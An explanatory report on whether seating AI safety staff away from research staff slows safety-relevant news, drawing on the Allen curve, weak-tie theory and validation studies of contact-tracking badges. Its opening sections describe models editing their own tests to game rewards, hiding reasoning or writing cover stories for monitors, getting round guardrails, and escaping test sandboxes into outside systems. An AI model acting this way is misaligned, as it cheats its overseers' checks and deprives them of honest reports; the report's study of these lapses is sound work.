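# Does seating AI safety teams apart from research teams reduce the flow of safety-relevant information?

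## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ some people to make the models more capable and others to find out whether the models are dangerous. The second group needs information from the first. Studies of engineers and scientists since the 1970s have found that colleagues talk less about technical matters the farther apart they sit. The drop is steep at first and then levels off, a pattern called the Allen curve after Thomas Allen, the MIT management scholar who described it. If the same happens in AI labs, seating could affect what safety staff learn and when.

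Suppose a researcher is training a model to write software, and the training process rewards the model whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. The scores jump, and the researcher finds that the model has started editing the tests instead of fixing the code. The researcher locks the test files, restarts the run and leaves a short note in the team's chat channel. Two floors away, a safety team is preparing the checks that the model must pass before release, and several of those checks assume that it leaves test files alone. Someone on the safety team might hear about the episode by chance three weeks later. If nobody does, the model might be released after passing checks that it could cheat on. Nobody hid anything, but the researcher saw the problem as a bug, fixed it, and had no particular reason to think that the safety team would care.

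The seating is invented, but the behaviour is plausible. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. Mills's anonymous sources added that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. The people running the training are the first to see this sort of behaviour.

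### The two teams and the news between them

In this report, a research team means the staff who design, train and improve a lab's models. People in the field often call them capabilities researchers. A safety team means the staff whose main job is to find, test for or reduce dangerous behaviour by those models or misuse of them. The roles overlap, since a safety researcher may well train models too.

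Safety work starts long before a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes this work by stage. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour. After public release, the company protects against misuse and then responds to incidents. A safety team that first hears about a model at the launch review has therefore missed most of the time it was supposed to spend working on it.

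Safety-relevant information is anything that would change a safety team's tests, advice or objections if the team knew it. This includes facts that nobody has labelled as a safety matter, such as the two-line note about edited tests. Odd training results like the one it describes are the kind of information most likely to look trivial to the person who has it.

Test results are easier to recognise. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Launch plans matter because the right tests depend on who will use a model, when, and with what tools. These plans include use inside the company because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

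Whether an incident is evidence about seating depends on what went wrong. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had got into real outside systems. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. Seating teams closer together could not have helped them share information that nobody had. Anthropic's case looks more like a failure of communication. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Because the misunderstanding was between two organisations rather than teams within one lab, it is weak evidence about where a lab should seat its teams.

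### Distance, reporting lines and locked doors

Physical separation means working in different rooms, floors, buildings or cities. Organisational separation means reporting to different managers, wherever people sit. An access restriction is a rule or lock that limits who may enter a room, see a system or discuss a project. OpenAI calls its version "tenting".

Physical distance, separate reporting lines and restrictions on sharing information are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A safety researcher may sit beside the people who train the models but report to a different vice-president. Two members of one team, with the same manager, may work in London and San Francisco. Colleagues at neighboring desks may not be allowed to discuss their work with each other.

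The distinction matters in the case of OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026. In July the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president's role as its head of safety left (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). In August The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. OpenAI said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

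The dispute concerns reporting lines. The Next Web gave a case for each arrangement. A single team has the whole picture, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Spreading the specialists among the teams that build the systems "puts the analysis next to the engineering". The article doesn't describe seating, so "next to" may not mean physically nearby. A specialist can join an engineering team without changing desks.

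The same confusion can affect research on distance. Managers tend to seat people near the colleagues they already work with, as Brown, Efstratiou and colleagues (2014) noted in *The architecture of innovation*, a study of a research institution that changed buildings. People who sit far apart therefore often have less to discuss, and in a simple comparison of near and distant colleagues, some of the organisation chart's effect will look like an effect of distance. An office move in which everyone keeps the same manager comes closer to isolating the effect of distance.

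### What nobody thinks to ask for

Safety staff can get a good deal of information by asking for it or looking it up, and distance should matter little for information of that kind. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of the public version of its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, but let an internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly read the redacted text. A member of that team knows that the text exists and roughly what it concerns, and can read it just as easily from another city.

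Some information also arrives without anyone asking for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts events into types, which monitors for models that probe or try to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. An alarm like this works the same wherever teams sit, but engineers have to decide beforehand what should trigger it. An alarm built for escapes could easily miss a model that edits its own test files.

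That leaves the information that safety staff would not know to ask for. To request the note about the edited tests, the safety team would already have to know that something strange had happened in that run, which is most of what the note contains. A standing question such as "has anything odd come up this week?" helps somewhat, but it relies on the researcher to judge which oddities matter to the safety team. In casual conversation, the researcher can complain about a wasted afternoon without making that judgement, and the listener can recognise why it matters. This is the main reason to think that informal contact, and so perhaps seating, could affect safety work.

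Allen's scheme, as Brown and colleagues describe it, divides workplace communication into three types. Communication for coordination helps people on the same project fit their work together. Communication for information keeps people in the same area up to date with their field. Communication for inspiration is "usually spontaneous", in Allen's words, and often happens between people from different units who work on different projects. In a lab, agreeing on a date for pre-release tests is coordination, and a talk on a new training method is information. The exchange in the coffee queue is closest to inspiration. Allen had creative ideas in mind, not warnings, so applying the label to hazards extends his meaning slightly, but in both cases something useful passes between groups that had no plan to talk. Managers generally know that they must provide for coordination and information, and they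 arrange offices and meetings accordingly, but they are most likely to leave inspiration to chance.

Sociologists have a related idea, the weak tie. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, measured a tie's strength by the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. The weak ties that matter here are occasional links between people in otherwise separate groups. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, then Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other, because both spend a lot of time with Ana and close friends tend to be alike. Circles of close friends therefore overlap, and their members have already heard much of what any one of them hears. A bridge is a link that provides the only path between two people, and so between their separate circles. It can hardly be a strong tie, since a strong tie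 would soon produce shared friends and with them a second path. Bridges are therefore weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges. Cutting the average weak tie should then harm the spread of news more than cutting the average strong one.

Granovetter's best-known evidence comes from professionals, technical workers and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who found the new job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. These figures are suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the middle band is wide enough to include people who met every week. Granovetter also credited Donald Light with the objection that most of anyone's ties are weak, so weak ties would carry most of the job news even if they had no special advantage. Granovetter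 had no baseline figures to test this.

The same study has a less famous result that may be more useful for an AI lab. Granovetter traced job information back to its source in 64 cases, and in 84% of them it had come directly from the employer or through one intermediary. If news in a lab spreads the same way, a safety team should not rely on hearing it through a long chain of people. The team needs someone who knows the person at the training run, or who knows somebody who does.

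### From distance to action

Counting conversations cannot settle whether seating affects safety, because a strange training result is harder to pass on than a job lead, and the listener may not know at once what to do with it. The full claim is that distance reduces contact, less contact means less talk about relevant matters, less talk means poorer understanding, and poorer understanding affects action, such as whether somebody changes a test or delays a launch.

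Each link can fail. People on the same corridor may never meet, while colleagues in different cities may speak every day by video. People who meet may talk only about other things, or access restrictions may forbid them to discuss safety-relevant information. They may also fail to understand each other. In teaching slides for executives, Allen called the transfer of documents "at best, an auxiliary process" and held that people must be in direct contact and understand each other to transfer knowledge. On that view, a safety specialist who has never trained a large model might hear all about the edited tests and not see why they matter. Finally, a team may understand the information and change nothing. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, the problem in those companies is at this last link, and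 moving desks would do little to fix it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the early links. Suppose that the safety and research teams have five conversations a week between them, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of turning to the odd training run, independently of the rest. The news then takes two weeks on average to reach the safety team, and the chance that it arrives within four weeks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the teams move apart and talk half as often, the average wait doubles to four weeks, which could matter a great deal if the launch is a month away. The chance that the news arrives within four weeks falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is a drop of less than half because the lost conversations were partly redundant. When contact is already rare, the loss is nearly proportional. Going from two conversations in the four weeks to one cuts the chance from 19% to 10%. These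 estimates apply only to news that no alarm, report or scheduled meeting would have delivered.

No published study appears to have measured the distance between safety and research staff inside an AI lab, the contact between them, or what the safety staff learned as a result. The nearest is probably *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers, who attack AI models to find their weaknesses. The researchers asked 15 people from industry and academia about the colleagues and departments involved before and after a red teamer identified a risk. Interviews of this kind can reveal that a warning was not passed on or acted on, but they cannot establish whether seating the teams closer together would have changed that.

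## Surveys of who talks to whom: the Allen curve

Thomas Allen's finding about distance came out of a larger project on how technical information travels through engineering and science organisations. *Managing the Flow of Technology* (Allen, 1977) summarises more than a decade of that work. *Research laboratory architecture and the structuring of communications* (Allen and Fusfeld, 1974) deals with the design of industrial laboratories, and *Architecture and communication among product development engineers* (Allen, 1997) returns to the subject.

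Allen used questionnaires and communication logs to find out which pairs of laboratory staff talked about technical matters at least once a week. He measured the distance between their desks as the distance a person would have to walk, so two desks could be far apart even if one was directly above the other, when the stairs were at the far end of the building. *What Is the Allen Curve?*, an article from the workplace-software company Happily.ai, gives a useful account of the method but wrongly describes this distance as a straight line.

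In teaching slides for executives, Allen plots the probability of weekly technical communication at distances from zero to 100 metres. The vertical scale stops at 0.25, so no more than about a quarter of pairs talked every week, even among the closest neighbours.

It is uncertain where the curve flattens. Most summaries give 50 metres. *What Is the Allen Curve?* points out that Kabo and colleagues, in a 2014 paper in *Research Policy*, put the sharp drop at 30 metres and cited two older studies alongside Allen's, including one by Kraut and colleagues from 1988. It also reports that a Wikipedia editor checked Allen's 1977 graph and saw the curve bottom out within 25 to 30 metres, with a probability of communication of about 0.05 at 50 metres. These figures are compatible if the steep part ends at around 30 metres and 50 metres is well into the flat part. The popular claim that people are four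 times as likely to talk to someone six feet away as to someone 60 feet away seems to have no traceable source.

### Reading the curve for two people

The formula p = 0.03 + 1/d illustrates the curve, though it is not Allen's own equation. Here d is the walking distance in metres and p is the probability that two people talk about technical matters at least weekly. The formula gives a probability below 0.25 at five metres or more and 0.05 at 50 metres, and the published descriptions specify little more than that.

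The formula gives 23% for two people five metres apart, about 10% at 15 metres and 5% at 50. The figure falls 13 percentage points between five and 15 metres, but only five more between 15 and 50, and one more between 50 and 100. If the real curve is anything like this, a lab that has already put its safety team at the other end of the floor loses little more communication by moving it to the building next door.

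The 5% is the share of pairs at that distance who talk weekly, not the chance that any given pair will talk in a given week. Some of those pairs may talk every week for years while most of the others never do. A researcher and a safety tester who have no habit of talking may therefore still not have talked after another month.

A researcher is more likely to talk to someone on the safety team than to any one member of it. Suppose a researcher has just found a model editing its own tests, and the safety team has ten members, all sitting the same distance away. If the pairs are independent, the chance that the researcher talks weekly to at least one of the ten is 93% at five metres, 64% at 15 metres and 40% at 50 metres. The real chances are probably lower, because contacts are concentrated among sociable researchers, while quiet ones may know nobody on the safety team. Only a limited number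 of people can sit within five metres of anyone, so a large lab has to choose who sits on the steep part of the curve.

### Departments, projects and floors

The formula so far is the same for all pairs, but people who share a department or a project have more reason to talk. Allen draws separate curves for pairs in the same department and pairs in different ones. In Allen's sketch, a shared department raises the probability of contact by an amount that depends on 1/N, where N is the number of people in the department, so two people in a department of eight are more likely to talk than two people in a department of 40. A shared project raises the probability further, by an amount that depends on how much a change in one person's part of the product forces changes in the other's, which Allen calls subsystem interdependence.

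Safety and research staff often share neither a department nor a project, which would put them on the lowest curve. Machine Design, an engineering trade magazine, reports from Allen's book that people without a common task had only a 5% chance of meaningful interaction once they sat more than ten metres apart. This second-hand figure implies an even steeper drop than the formula above. If it is right, a safety team gains little from moving onto the research floor unless its desks are right beside the researchers'. Giving a safety specialist and a researcher a joint task, such as writing the pre-release tests for one model, might increase communication more than moving either of them.

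Later company data suggest that people interact much more when they share a floor. *The Truth About Open Offices* (Bernstein and Waber, 2019) describes a study at the headquarters of a consumer products company by Humanyze, an analytics firm that Waber headed. Teammates who shared a floor were six times as likely to interact as teammates on different floors. People on different teams were nine times as likely to interact if they shared a floor.

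The second ratio is the relevant one for a safety team, but it doesn't show how often people on different teams talked to begin with. To use invented figures, putting a floor between two people might cut their chance of talking from 60% to 10% if they are teammates, and from 9% to 1% if they are on different teams. The teammates lose far more contact in absolute terms, but they still have a shared manager and a weekly meeting, while the people on different teams are left with almost no contact.

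Bernstein and Waber also found that at a retailer's main campus of more than a dozen buildings, only 10% of communications were between people whose desks were over 500 metres apart. They took this as a reason to put people in the same building and ideally on the same floor. But we can't tell whether the figure supports that advice without knowing what share of all pairs of employees sat that far apart. Distance made a large difference if the share was half, but none if it was 10%.

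Seating safety staff nearer to researchers also moves some of them away from each other. Allen describes the same dilemma in product development. A project team brings different specialists together under one manager, which makes their work easier to coordinate but cuts them off from others in their own speciality. Allen warns that, in the extreme, this gradually erodes the organisation's technical base. Departments keep people in the same speciality together but make work across specialities harder to coordinate. Allen's rule is to favour departments when knowledge in the field changes quickly and project teams when the parts of the work depend heavily on each other. Safety work at an AI lab probably meets both conditions, so the rule doesn't settle where its specialists should sit.

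### Gatekeepers

A few people do a large share of the talking, which averages do not show. Allen compared each laboratory's high communicators with their colleagues. The high communicators read significantly more refereed journals in nine of ten laboratories, and had significantly more informal contacts outside the organisation in all seven laboratories where Allen compared such contacts. Allen called these people gatekeepers. They bring in outside knowledge and pass it on to colleagues who would not have looked for it.

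Gatekeepers tend to be the best technical performers in the organisation, and most are first-level supervisors or below. According to Allen, everyone knows who they are, but management cannot create them.

The gatekeepers in these studies linked a laboratory to the outside world, whereas a safety team needs links to a department in its own company. If the pattern holds there too, appointing a liaison officer may not be enough, because researchers may not bring odd results to someone whose technical judgement they don't respect. Where some people sit would also matter much more than where others do. If the safety team hears about training runs through one well-liked engineer, moving that engineer to another building could disrupt communication more than the average curve would predict.

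Allen also noticed that engineers who had worked abroad and then come home made good international gatekeepers. Visiting engineers from other countries did not, because they had too few contacts in the laboratory they were visiting, despite having plenty abroad. By analogy, a safety specialist who spends six months on a research team and returns may be more useful to the safety team than one who moves there permanently and gradually loses touch.

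Allen thought moving people was the most effective way to move knowledge, and said the move could be organisational or geographical. Somebody who transfers keeps some old contacts and can refer new colleagues to them. Over time this may link two teams that still sit far apart, so rotating staff is a partial alternative to seating the teams together.

### Telephones, e-mail and the claim about Waber's data

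People who sit far apart can still call or write to each other. If they did so more as distance grew, the curve for face-to-face contact would exaggerate how much information is lost.

Allen and Oscar Hauptman studied the question in a 1987 paper on communication technologies. Slides on MIT OpenCourseWare present their comparison of telephone and face-to-face contact within a floor, within a building, within a site and between sites. They split the contacts by whether the information was simple or complex, and the slides give the result the heading "'Bandwidth' limitation". The idea is that a telephone call works well enough for passing on a date or a part number but is a poor substitute for meeting in person when two people need to work through something complicated. The date of pre-release tests is usually simple information in this sense, while an account of how a model cheated in training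 is complex, especially if the researcher doesn't yet understand it.

The telephone's share of contacts can rise with distance even while the number of calls falls. For example, if two colleagues who sit near each other meet ten times a month and phone each other twice, the telephone accounts for 17% of their contacts. If two colleagues in different buildings meet once and phone once, it accounts for 50%, but they make half as many calls. According to *What Is the Allen Curve?*, Allen and the architect Günter Henn concluded in a 2006 book that contact through every medium falls with distance, and that people who meet often also phone and e-mail each other more.

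Allen's plot of the probabilities of meeting and telephoning also shows how rare contact can be. Both scales run from 0.05 down to 0.0001, or one pair in ten thousand, which is far below the 5% at which the distance curve seems to level off. That levelling off probably describes people who share a site, so it would be unwise to extend it to colleagues in London and San Francisco.

A popular modern version of the claim is that studies by Ben Waber show that both face-to-face and digital communication follow the Allen curve. Bernstein and Waber attribute it to research at the MIT Media Lab in which Waber took part. They write that the probability of two people interacting, physically or digitally, is "directly proportional to the distance between their desks". Read literally, this means that people interact more the farther apart they sit. Bernstein and Waber clearly meant the reverse, but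 the error shows how imprecisely the claim has been repeated.

They link to Lindsay, Waber and Magnolfi (2014) for support. *Workspaces That Move People* refers readers to a sidebar titled "The Allen Curve Holds", and its main text gives no dataset, sample size or range of distances for the claim. There is no further source to follow, so the claim cannot be traced to published data.

An MIT thesis, *Sensing Informal Networks in Organizations*, may be part of the missing evidence. Its abstract reports that employees who sat far apart were less likely to exchange e-mail at a company where some staff had moved to flexible seating. The company could be the furniture manufacturer that Lindsay and colleagues describe, though this is unconfirmed. That manufacturer made a similar change and studied its sales and marketing staff, and the thesis also concerns teams along a sales cycle.

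Better evidence comes from Sevtsuk, Chancey and colleagues (2022). *Spatial structure of workplace and communication between colleagues* used anonymised e-mail records from MIT for February 2020, the month before the pandemic emptied the campus. The researchers counted the messages exchanged between 33 departments, laboratories and research groups, with 1,455 office occupants in total, and adjusted for the number of people in each. They then modelled the routes people were likely to walk to work, and how crowded the corridors and dining areas were.

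Units closer together generally exchanged more e-mail, but the type of route between them also mattered. In Times Higher Education, Sevtsuk explained that proximity had a weaker effect when the likely path between two offices went outdoors. MIT News reported that units near the same dining facilities also e-mailed each other more, and that a crowded cafeteria, if anything, seemed to help. Crowded corridors had the opposite effect, perhaps because people in a busy passage say hello and keep walking. For a lab that can't put its teams on one floor, a shared cafeteria might therefore help more than a shared entrance. But Sevtsuk and colleagues describe their results as only "limited evidence" that planners can use space to encourage exchange.

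*What Is the Allen Curve?* cites another test, closer to a lab's open chat channels. In 2014, Lekse and Recker studied an internal social network that linked 897 Australian supermarket stores. Everyone could read every conversation, yet staff interacted less with distant stores. Open access to a channel doesn't make people equally interested in everyone's posts, so the safety team might not read the researcher's note about the edited tests even if it were open to the whole company.

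Together, these studies make it likely that electronic contact also falls with distance. They do not show that it falls as steeply as face-to-face contact or levels off at the same point, which is what "follows the Allen curve" should mean.

### How much of this is due to distance?

Managers seat people near the colleagues they work with, and this alone can produce an Allen curve. Suppose distance has no effect on who talks to whom. Two people on the same project have a 40% chance of talking weekly, wherever they sit, and two people on different projects have a 2% chance. If half of all neighbouring pairs share a project but only one in 20 distant pairs does, then 21% of neighbouring pairs and about 4% of distant pairs talk weekly. These rates are close to the numbers in the illustrative formula, even though moving two people's desks would not change their chance of talking weekly.

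Allen studied who talked to whom using netgraphs, grids that list the same people along both sides and mark each pair who communicate. One covered more than 600 software developers. Sorting the names by department puts colleagues together, so their contacts appear as blocks. Sorting by building and floor can also produce blocks. When each department has its own floor, the two charts will be almost identical, so they can't show whether department or location explains the contacts.

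Separating pairs within a department from pairs in different departments removes only part of the problem, because managers also arrange desks within a department by project, and friends may ask to sit together. Studying new partnerships works somewhat better, since a partnership that doesn't exist yet is less likely to be the reason for the seating. Kabo and colleagues measured how much researchers' daily walking routes overlapped in two academic buildings. *What Is the Allen Curve?* reports that researchers with more overlap were more likely to begin new collaborations. But a department may have put them on the same corridor because it expected them to work together.

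Selection probably doesn't explain the whole curve, since walking takes time and people run into their neighbours. But surveys of existing seating can't show how much of the lost communication a lab would recover by moving its safety team. Studies of office moves and closures are better evidence for that.

The survey answers also contain errors because people forget conversations, and a two-minute chat in a corridor is easier to forget than an hour spent on a design problem. Allen's curve is too flat if people mostly forget brief chats with neighbours, and too steep if they mostly forget occasional talks with people from other floors. The second error would be more serious here, because those occasional talks are the weak ties between teams. E-mail records don't depend on memory, but they leave out everything people say aloud.

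A count of conversations also doesn't measure what anyone learned from them. Lindsay and colleagues, whose work used data from thousands of wearable badges, wrote, "We don't measure the content of interactions, but that doesn't matter." They argued that performance usually improves when people run into each other more, whatever they talk about. That may be a reasonable assumption for a sales department, but a safety team needs specific facts about the models.

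Counting conversations could also understate the value of sitting close together. Allen held that engineers define technical problems in terms of their own organisation's culture, and that outsiders who don't understand the culture cannot fully understand the problem. He thought the same barrier exists between departments of one company. Safety staff who sit among researchers for a year may learn which results the researchers find normal and which make them uneasy, and could then get more from a short conversation than a visitor would from a long one. In his slides, Allen compares how well engineers handled project transitions when they sat together and when they sat apart, and reports a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). How well a transition goes is closer to what a safety team cares about than the number of conversations, but companies that seat engineers together for a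 handover may also manage the rest of it better.

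## How wearable sensors detect contact, and how accurately

Wearable sensors log encounters as they happen, so they don't depend on memory as Allen's surveys did. But most of them detect conversation only indirectly, through a physical sign that usually goes with it, such as two people standing close together and facing each other. They can therefore record contact when nobody is talking and miss conversations that do take place.

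### How an RFID badge registers a contact

An RFID (radio-frequency identification) badge is a small battery-powered radio tag that people wear on the chest, often behind a name card. *Dynamics of person-to-person interactions from distributed RFID sensor networks* (Cattuto, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2010) describes how a widely used design works.

Each badge alternates between receiving radio packets and broadcasting its own, which are short, very weak bursts of data that include the badge's identity number. At the lowest power setting, another badge can pick up a packet only within about 1 to 1.5 metres. Water in the wearer's body absorbs radio waves at the badge's frequency, so the packet can travel forwards from the chest but not back through the torso. Two badges therefore connect when their wearers are close and face to face, but not when they stand back to back.

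When a badge receives one of these packets, it sends a report to readers installed around the building, using a stronger signal on a separate channel. The readers pass the report to a central server, which adds the time. The stronger signal travels much farther than the contact packets, so a few readers can cover a large indoor area. The system does not record contacts outside the readers' range.

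Two nearby badges exchange at most about one packet a second, and some packets fail to arrive. Cattuto and colleagues therefore divided time into 20-second windows. They counted two people as in contact during a window if their badges exchanged at least one lowest-power packet, and they counted the contact as over when a whole window passed without one. They tuned the system to detect two people face to face within any 20 seconds with a probability above 99%.

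Suppose a researcher stops at a safety tester's desk to describe a strange training run. Their badges record contact while the two face each other. If they then turn to look at the same screen, the badges point the same way and soon stop recording contact, even though the useful part of the conversation may have just begun.

### What other devices record

Other sources of data cover larger areas but say less about whether two people were talking.

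| Source | What a record means | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| RFID badge | Two wearers were close and facing each other | About 1 to 1.5 metres |
| Infrared sensor | Two badges faced each other with a clear line of sight | About 1 metre |
| Bluetooth | Two devices were somewhere near each other | Often 10 to 20 metres indoors |
| Wi-Fi | Two phones picked up similar sets of access points | Roughly a room |
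| Door-badge log | Somebody's card opened a door | A floor or a building |

In *The Promise and Perils of Wearable Sensors in Organizational Research*, Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues (2015) tested a sociometric badge the size of a deck of cards, with infrared, Bluetooth, a motion sensor and microphones. They fixed 12 badges to each of two boards and placed the boards between one and 40 metres apart. The infrared sensors made about 16 detections a minute at one metre, a few at two metres and none beyond that. People often talk from three or four metres away, so infrared misses a lot of real contact. The Bluetooth signal should fade out at about 10 metres, but some badges still detected each other at 40. It also passed through barriers that would stop a conversation, so the badges could record two people on either side of an office wall as being together.

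Signals weaken with distance, so researchers have tried to use signal strength to tell nearby devices from distant ones. Chaffin and colleagues found that ignoring weak signals removed many but not all of the long-distance detections. In *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, Basner, Rennie and colleagues (2026) gave Bluetooth wrist devices to two winter crews at Concordia, a research station in Antarctica. They found signal strength too unreliable to use, so they recorded only whether one device had detected another.

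Wi-Fi sensing can use the access points already in the building. *Inferring Person-to-person Proximity Using WiFi Signals* (2016) used students' phones, which scanned for nearby access points every five minutes and recorded their signal strength. Two phones with similar readings are probably close together. But with scans five minutes apart, a two-minute conversation has at most a 40% chance of coinciding with one.

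Door-badge logs are even less detailed. They can usefully show that no safety team card opened the door to the research floor in a given month, but not whether anyone who went in spoke to a researcher.

*Preferentiality and bandwidth drive tie activity in online and offline ego networks* (2026) found that people concentrate their conversations, online and face to face, on a few favoured contacts, while the time they spend in the same place as others is spread far more evenly. The paper interprets data on shared location as a measure of exposure, not of a choice to interact. Moving a team to another floor changes exposure almost by definition, so Bluetooth or Wi-Fi data could show a large effect even if people talked as much as before.

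### Checking the badges against video

*The validity of RFID badges measuring face-to-face interactions* (Elmer, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2019) tested RFID badges at an after-work get-together at a Swiss university. Eleven people ate, drank and talked in a room of about 20 square metres while a camera filmed them for 76.7 minutes. Two coders then watched the video and counted a pair of guests as interacting if they talked or listened to each other, or belonged to the same group conversation, for more than 10 seconds. As a check, both coders watched the same 13.5 minutes, and they agreed almost perfectly.

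Eleven people make 55 pairs, so the video covered about 70 hours of pair time. The researchers compared the video with the badge data second by second. The video showed interaction in 20.3% of that time, and the badges recorded it in 12.0%. Sensitivity, the share of real contact that the badges recorded, was 50%. Specificity, the share of non-contact that the badges recorded as non-contact, was 97%.

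This is far below the 99% detection rate that Cattuto and colleagues aimed for, but their target was for well-positioned badges over 20 seconds. When people at a party turn, gesture or hold drinks in front of their chests, the signal drops out and returns, so one long conversation appears in the data as several short ones.

Elmer and colleagues therefore filled any gap of less than 75 seconds between two signals from the same pair. This raised sensitivity to 65% and lowered specificity to 94.7%. They also tried deleting very short signals as noise, but this removed too much real contact. It also didn't help to assume that two people who were both talking to a third were talking to each other.

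Gap filling raised overall accuracy, the share of all seconds that the badges classified correctly, from 87.5% to 88.9%. Badges that never detected any contact would have scored about 80%, because the average pair was not interacting for about 80% of the time.

A second study compared the badges with people's own reports. Seventy-three new students wore them during a welcome weekend at a Swiss camp house, and 51 later answered a survey that asked who they had had pleasant interactions with. The badges recorded these students spending more time with the people they named than with those they didn't, by about 1.0 standard deviations in the raw data and 1.2 after gap filling.

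This is decent evidence that the badges can identify who spends a lot of time together over a weekend. It is weaker evidence that any single recorded contact was real, or that the badges detect brief contacts that nobody would think to name. A researcher asked about pleasant interactions probably wouldn't mention a two-minute complaint about a wasted afternoon.

### When most recorded contact is false

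Elmer and colleagues concluded from the high specificity that a recorded contact is likely to be real. That was true at their party, where about 76% of the recorded contact time was real after gap filling. But pairs there interacted for a fifth of the time on average. A researcher and a safety tester on different teams will usually interact much less, so a smaller share of their recorded contact time will probably be real.

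Suppose two people wearing badges are in contact for 2% of the time, or 20 minutes out of 1,000. At 65% sensitivity, the badges record 13 of those minutes. At 94.7% specificity, they also wrongly record contact for 5.3% of the other 980 minutes, or about 52 minutes. Only 20% of the roughly 65 recorded minutes are real contact. If the pair were in contact for 20% of the time, the same badges would record 130 real minutes and about 42 false ones, so 75% of the recorded contact would be real.

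Gap filling makes this problem slightly worse. Without it, at 50% sensitivity and 97% specificity, about 25% of the recorded contact time would be real for the pair that is rarely in contact. A lab that wants to find rare links between teams may be better off with the unfilled data, even though they miss more contact.

False contacts can also distort a comparison between two seating plans. Suppose that a lab moves the teams apart and true contact between the pair falls by 50%, from 2% to 1%. If the false-contact rate stays the same, recorded contact falls by only 9%, from 65 minutes to 59, and the lab concludes that the move did little harm. But if the move puts the pair on different floors, where they can't set off each other's RFID badges by accident, recorded contact falls by 90%, from 65 minutes to 6.5.

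A lab that knew the error rates could correct for them by subtracting the false-contact rate from the recorded share of time, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-contact rate. For the pair before the move, this gives (0.065 − 0.053) / (0.65 − 0.053), or the true 2%. But a small error in the assumed false-contact rate can distort the result. If the lab assumed a rate of 4% rather than 5.3%, it would estimate true contact at about 4%, twice the real figure.

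The badges may record fewer false contacts in an ordinary office than they did at the party. The guests had less than two square metres each, so they could easily end up facing someone in a different conversation. Office workers on different teams spend most of the day out of range of each other. If only a tenth of the pair's 980 minutes of non-contact are as crowded as the party, perhaps in the lunch queue, and the rest produce no false contacts, then falsely recorded contact falls from 52 minutes to about five. In that case, 71% of the recorded contact is real.

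Whether sensors record a contact depends on which way people face as well as how crowded they are. Cattuto and colleagues found that a packed conference audience produced practically no contacts while everyone faced the speaker, so desks in rows should produce fairly few false contacts. But two people working silently at facing desks less than a metre and a half apart could register as in contact for hours. A lab would have to check its badges against observation in its own building, ideally both before and after a move.

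### Finding the links between teams

Chaffin and colleagues ran a test that resembles a safety team's situation. Three student teams worked in separate rooms while a few observers moved between them, and everyone wore a sociometric badge. Over 13 sessions with 235 people, the researchers tried to identify the observers from the Bluetooth data alone.

The correlation between being an observer and having detections with other teams was 0.43 when even weak signals counted, and 0.16 when only the strongest did. But the weak signals also linked team members who had hardly left their rooms, probably because Bluetooth passes through walls. A middle setting gave the most accurate map of the whole network, although it was worse at picking out the observers. In an AI lab, a setting that counts weak signals could make safety staff appear to mix all day with researchers behind a locked door.

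Chaffin and colleagues also had 14 members of a university research team wear the badges for six weeks. The Bluetooth data agreed moderately well with the members' own estimates of the time they had spent together (a correlation of 0.51 at the most lenient setting). Some of the disagreements had simple explanations. Two graduate students sat in a professor's class for at least three hours a week, which the badges recorded as contact but the people apparently did not count. One undergraduate appeared to spend an extraordinary amount of time in the laboratory because the student had left the badge there, switched on.

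Some badges are also more sensitive than others. In the board test, about 8% of the variation in Bluetooth detections came from differences between badges. A longer study doesn't average this out, because the same error recurs every day, making the person with the most sensitive badge look more sociable than they are.

Early microphones in wearable sensors did poorly at telling talking from standing nearby. When volunteers read from a script, the speaking times from the manufacturer's recommended method correlated at only 0.15 with the true ones. The best of the eight settings that Chaffin and colleagues tried reached 0.36.

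In *How honest are the signals?*, Kayhan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested badges from the same manufacturer. The company, by then called Humanyze, was also behind the comparison of floors that Bernstein and Waber reported. The researchers played a simulated conversation through two loudspeakers with a badge beneath each. Each loudspeaker had six turns, but the badges counted 54 and 67. In another test, the badges' clocks were up to 35 seconds apart, enough to place an answer before its question. RFID systems that use a central server to time every report avoid this timing error.

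Newer devices look more accurate. *SocialPulse* (Ahmed, Petz and colleagues, 2026) used a smartwatch to detect interactions from sound in 15-second windows, and reports a sensitivity of 91% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 90.4%. This implies a specificity of about 90%, so false detections would still outnumber correct ones if interactions were rare. Identifying the other person is a separate problem.

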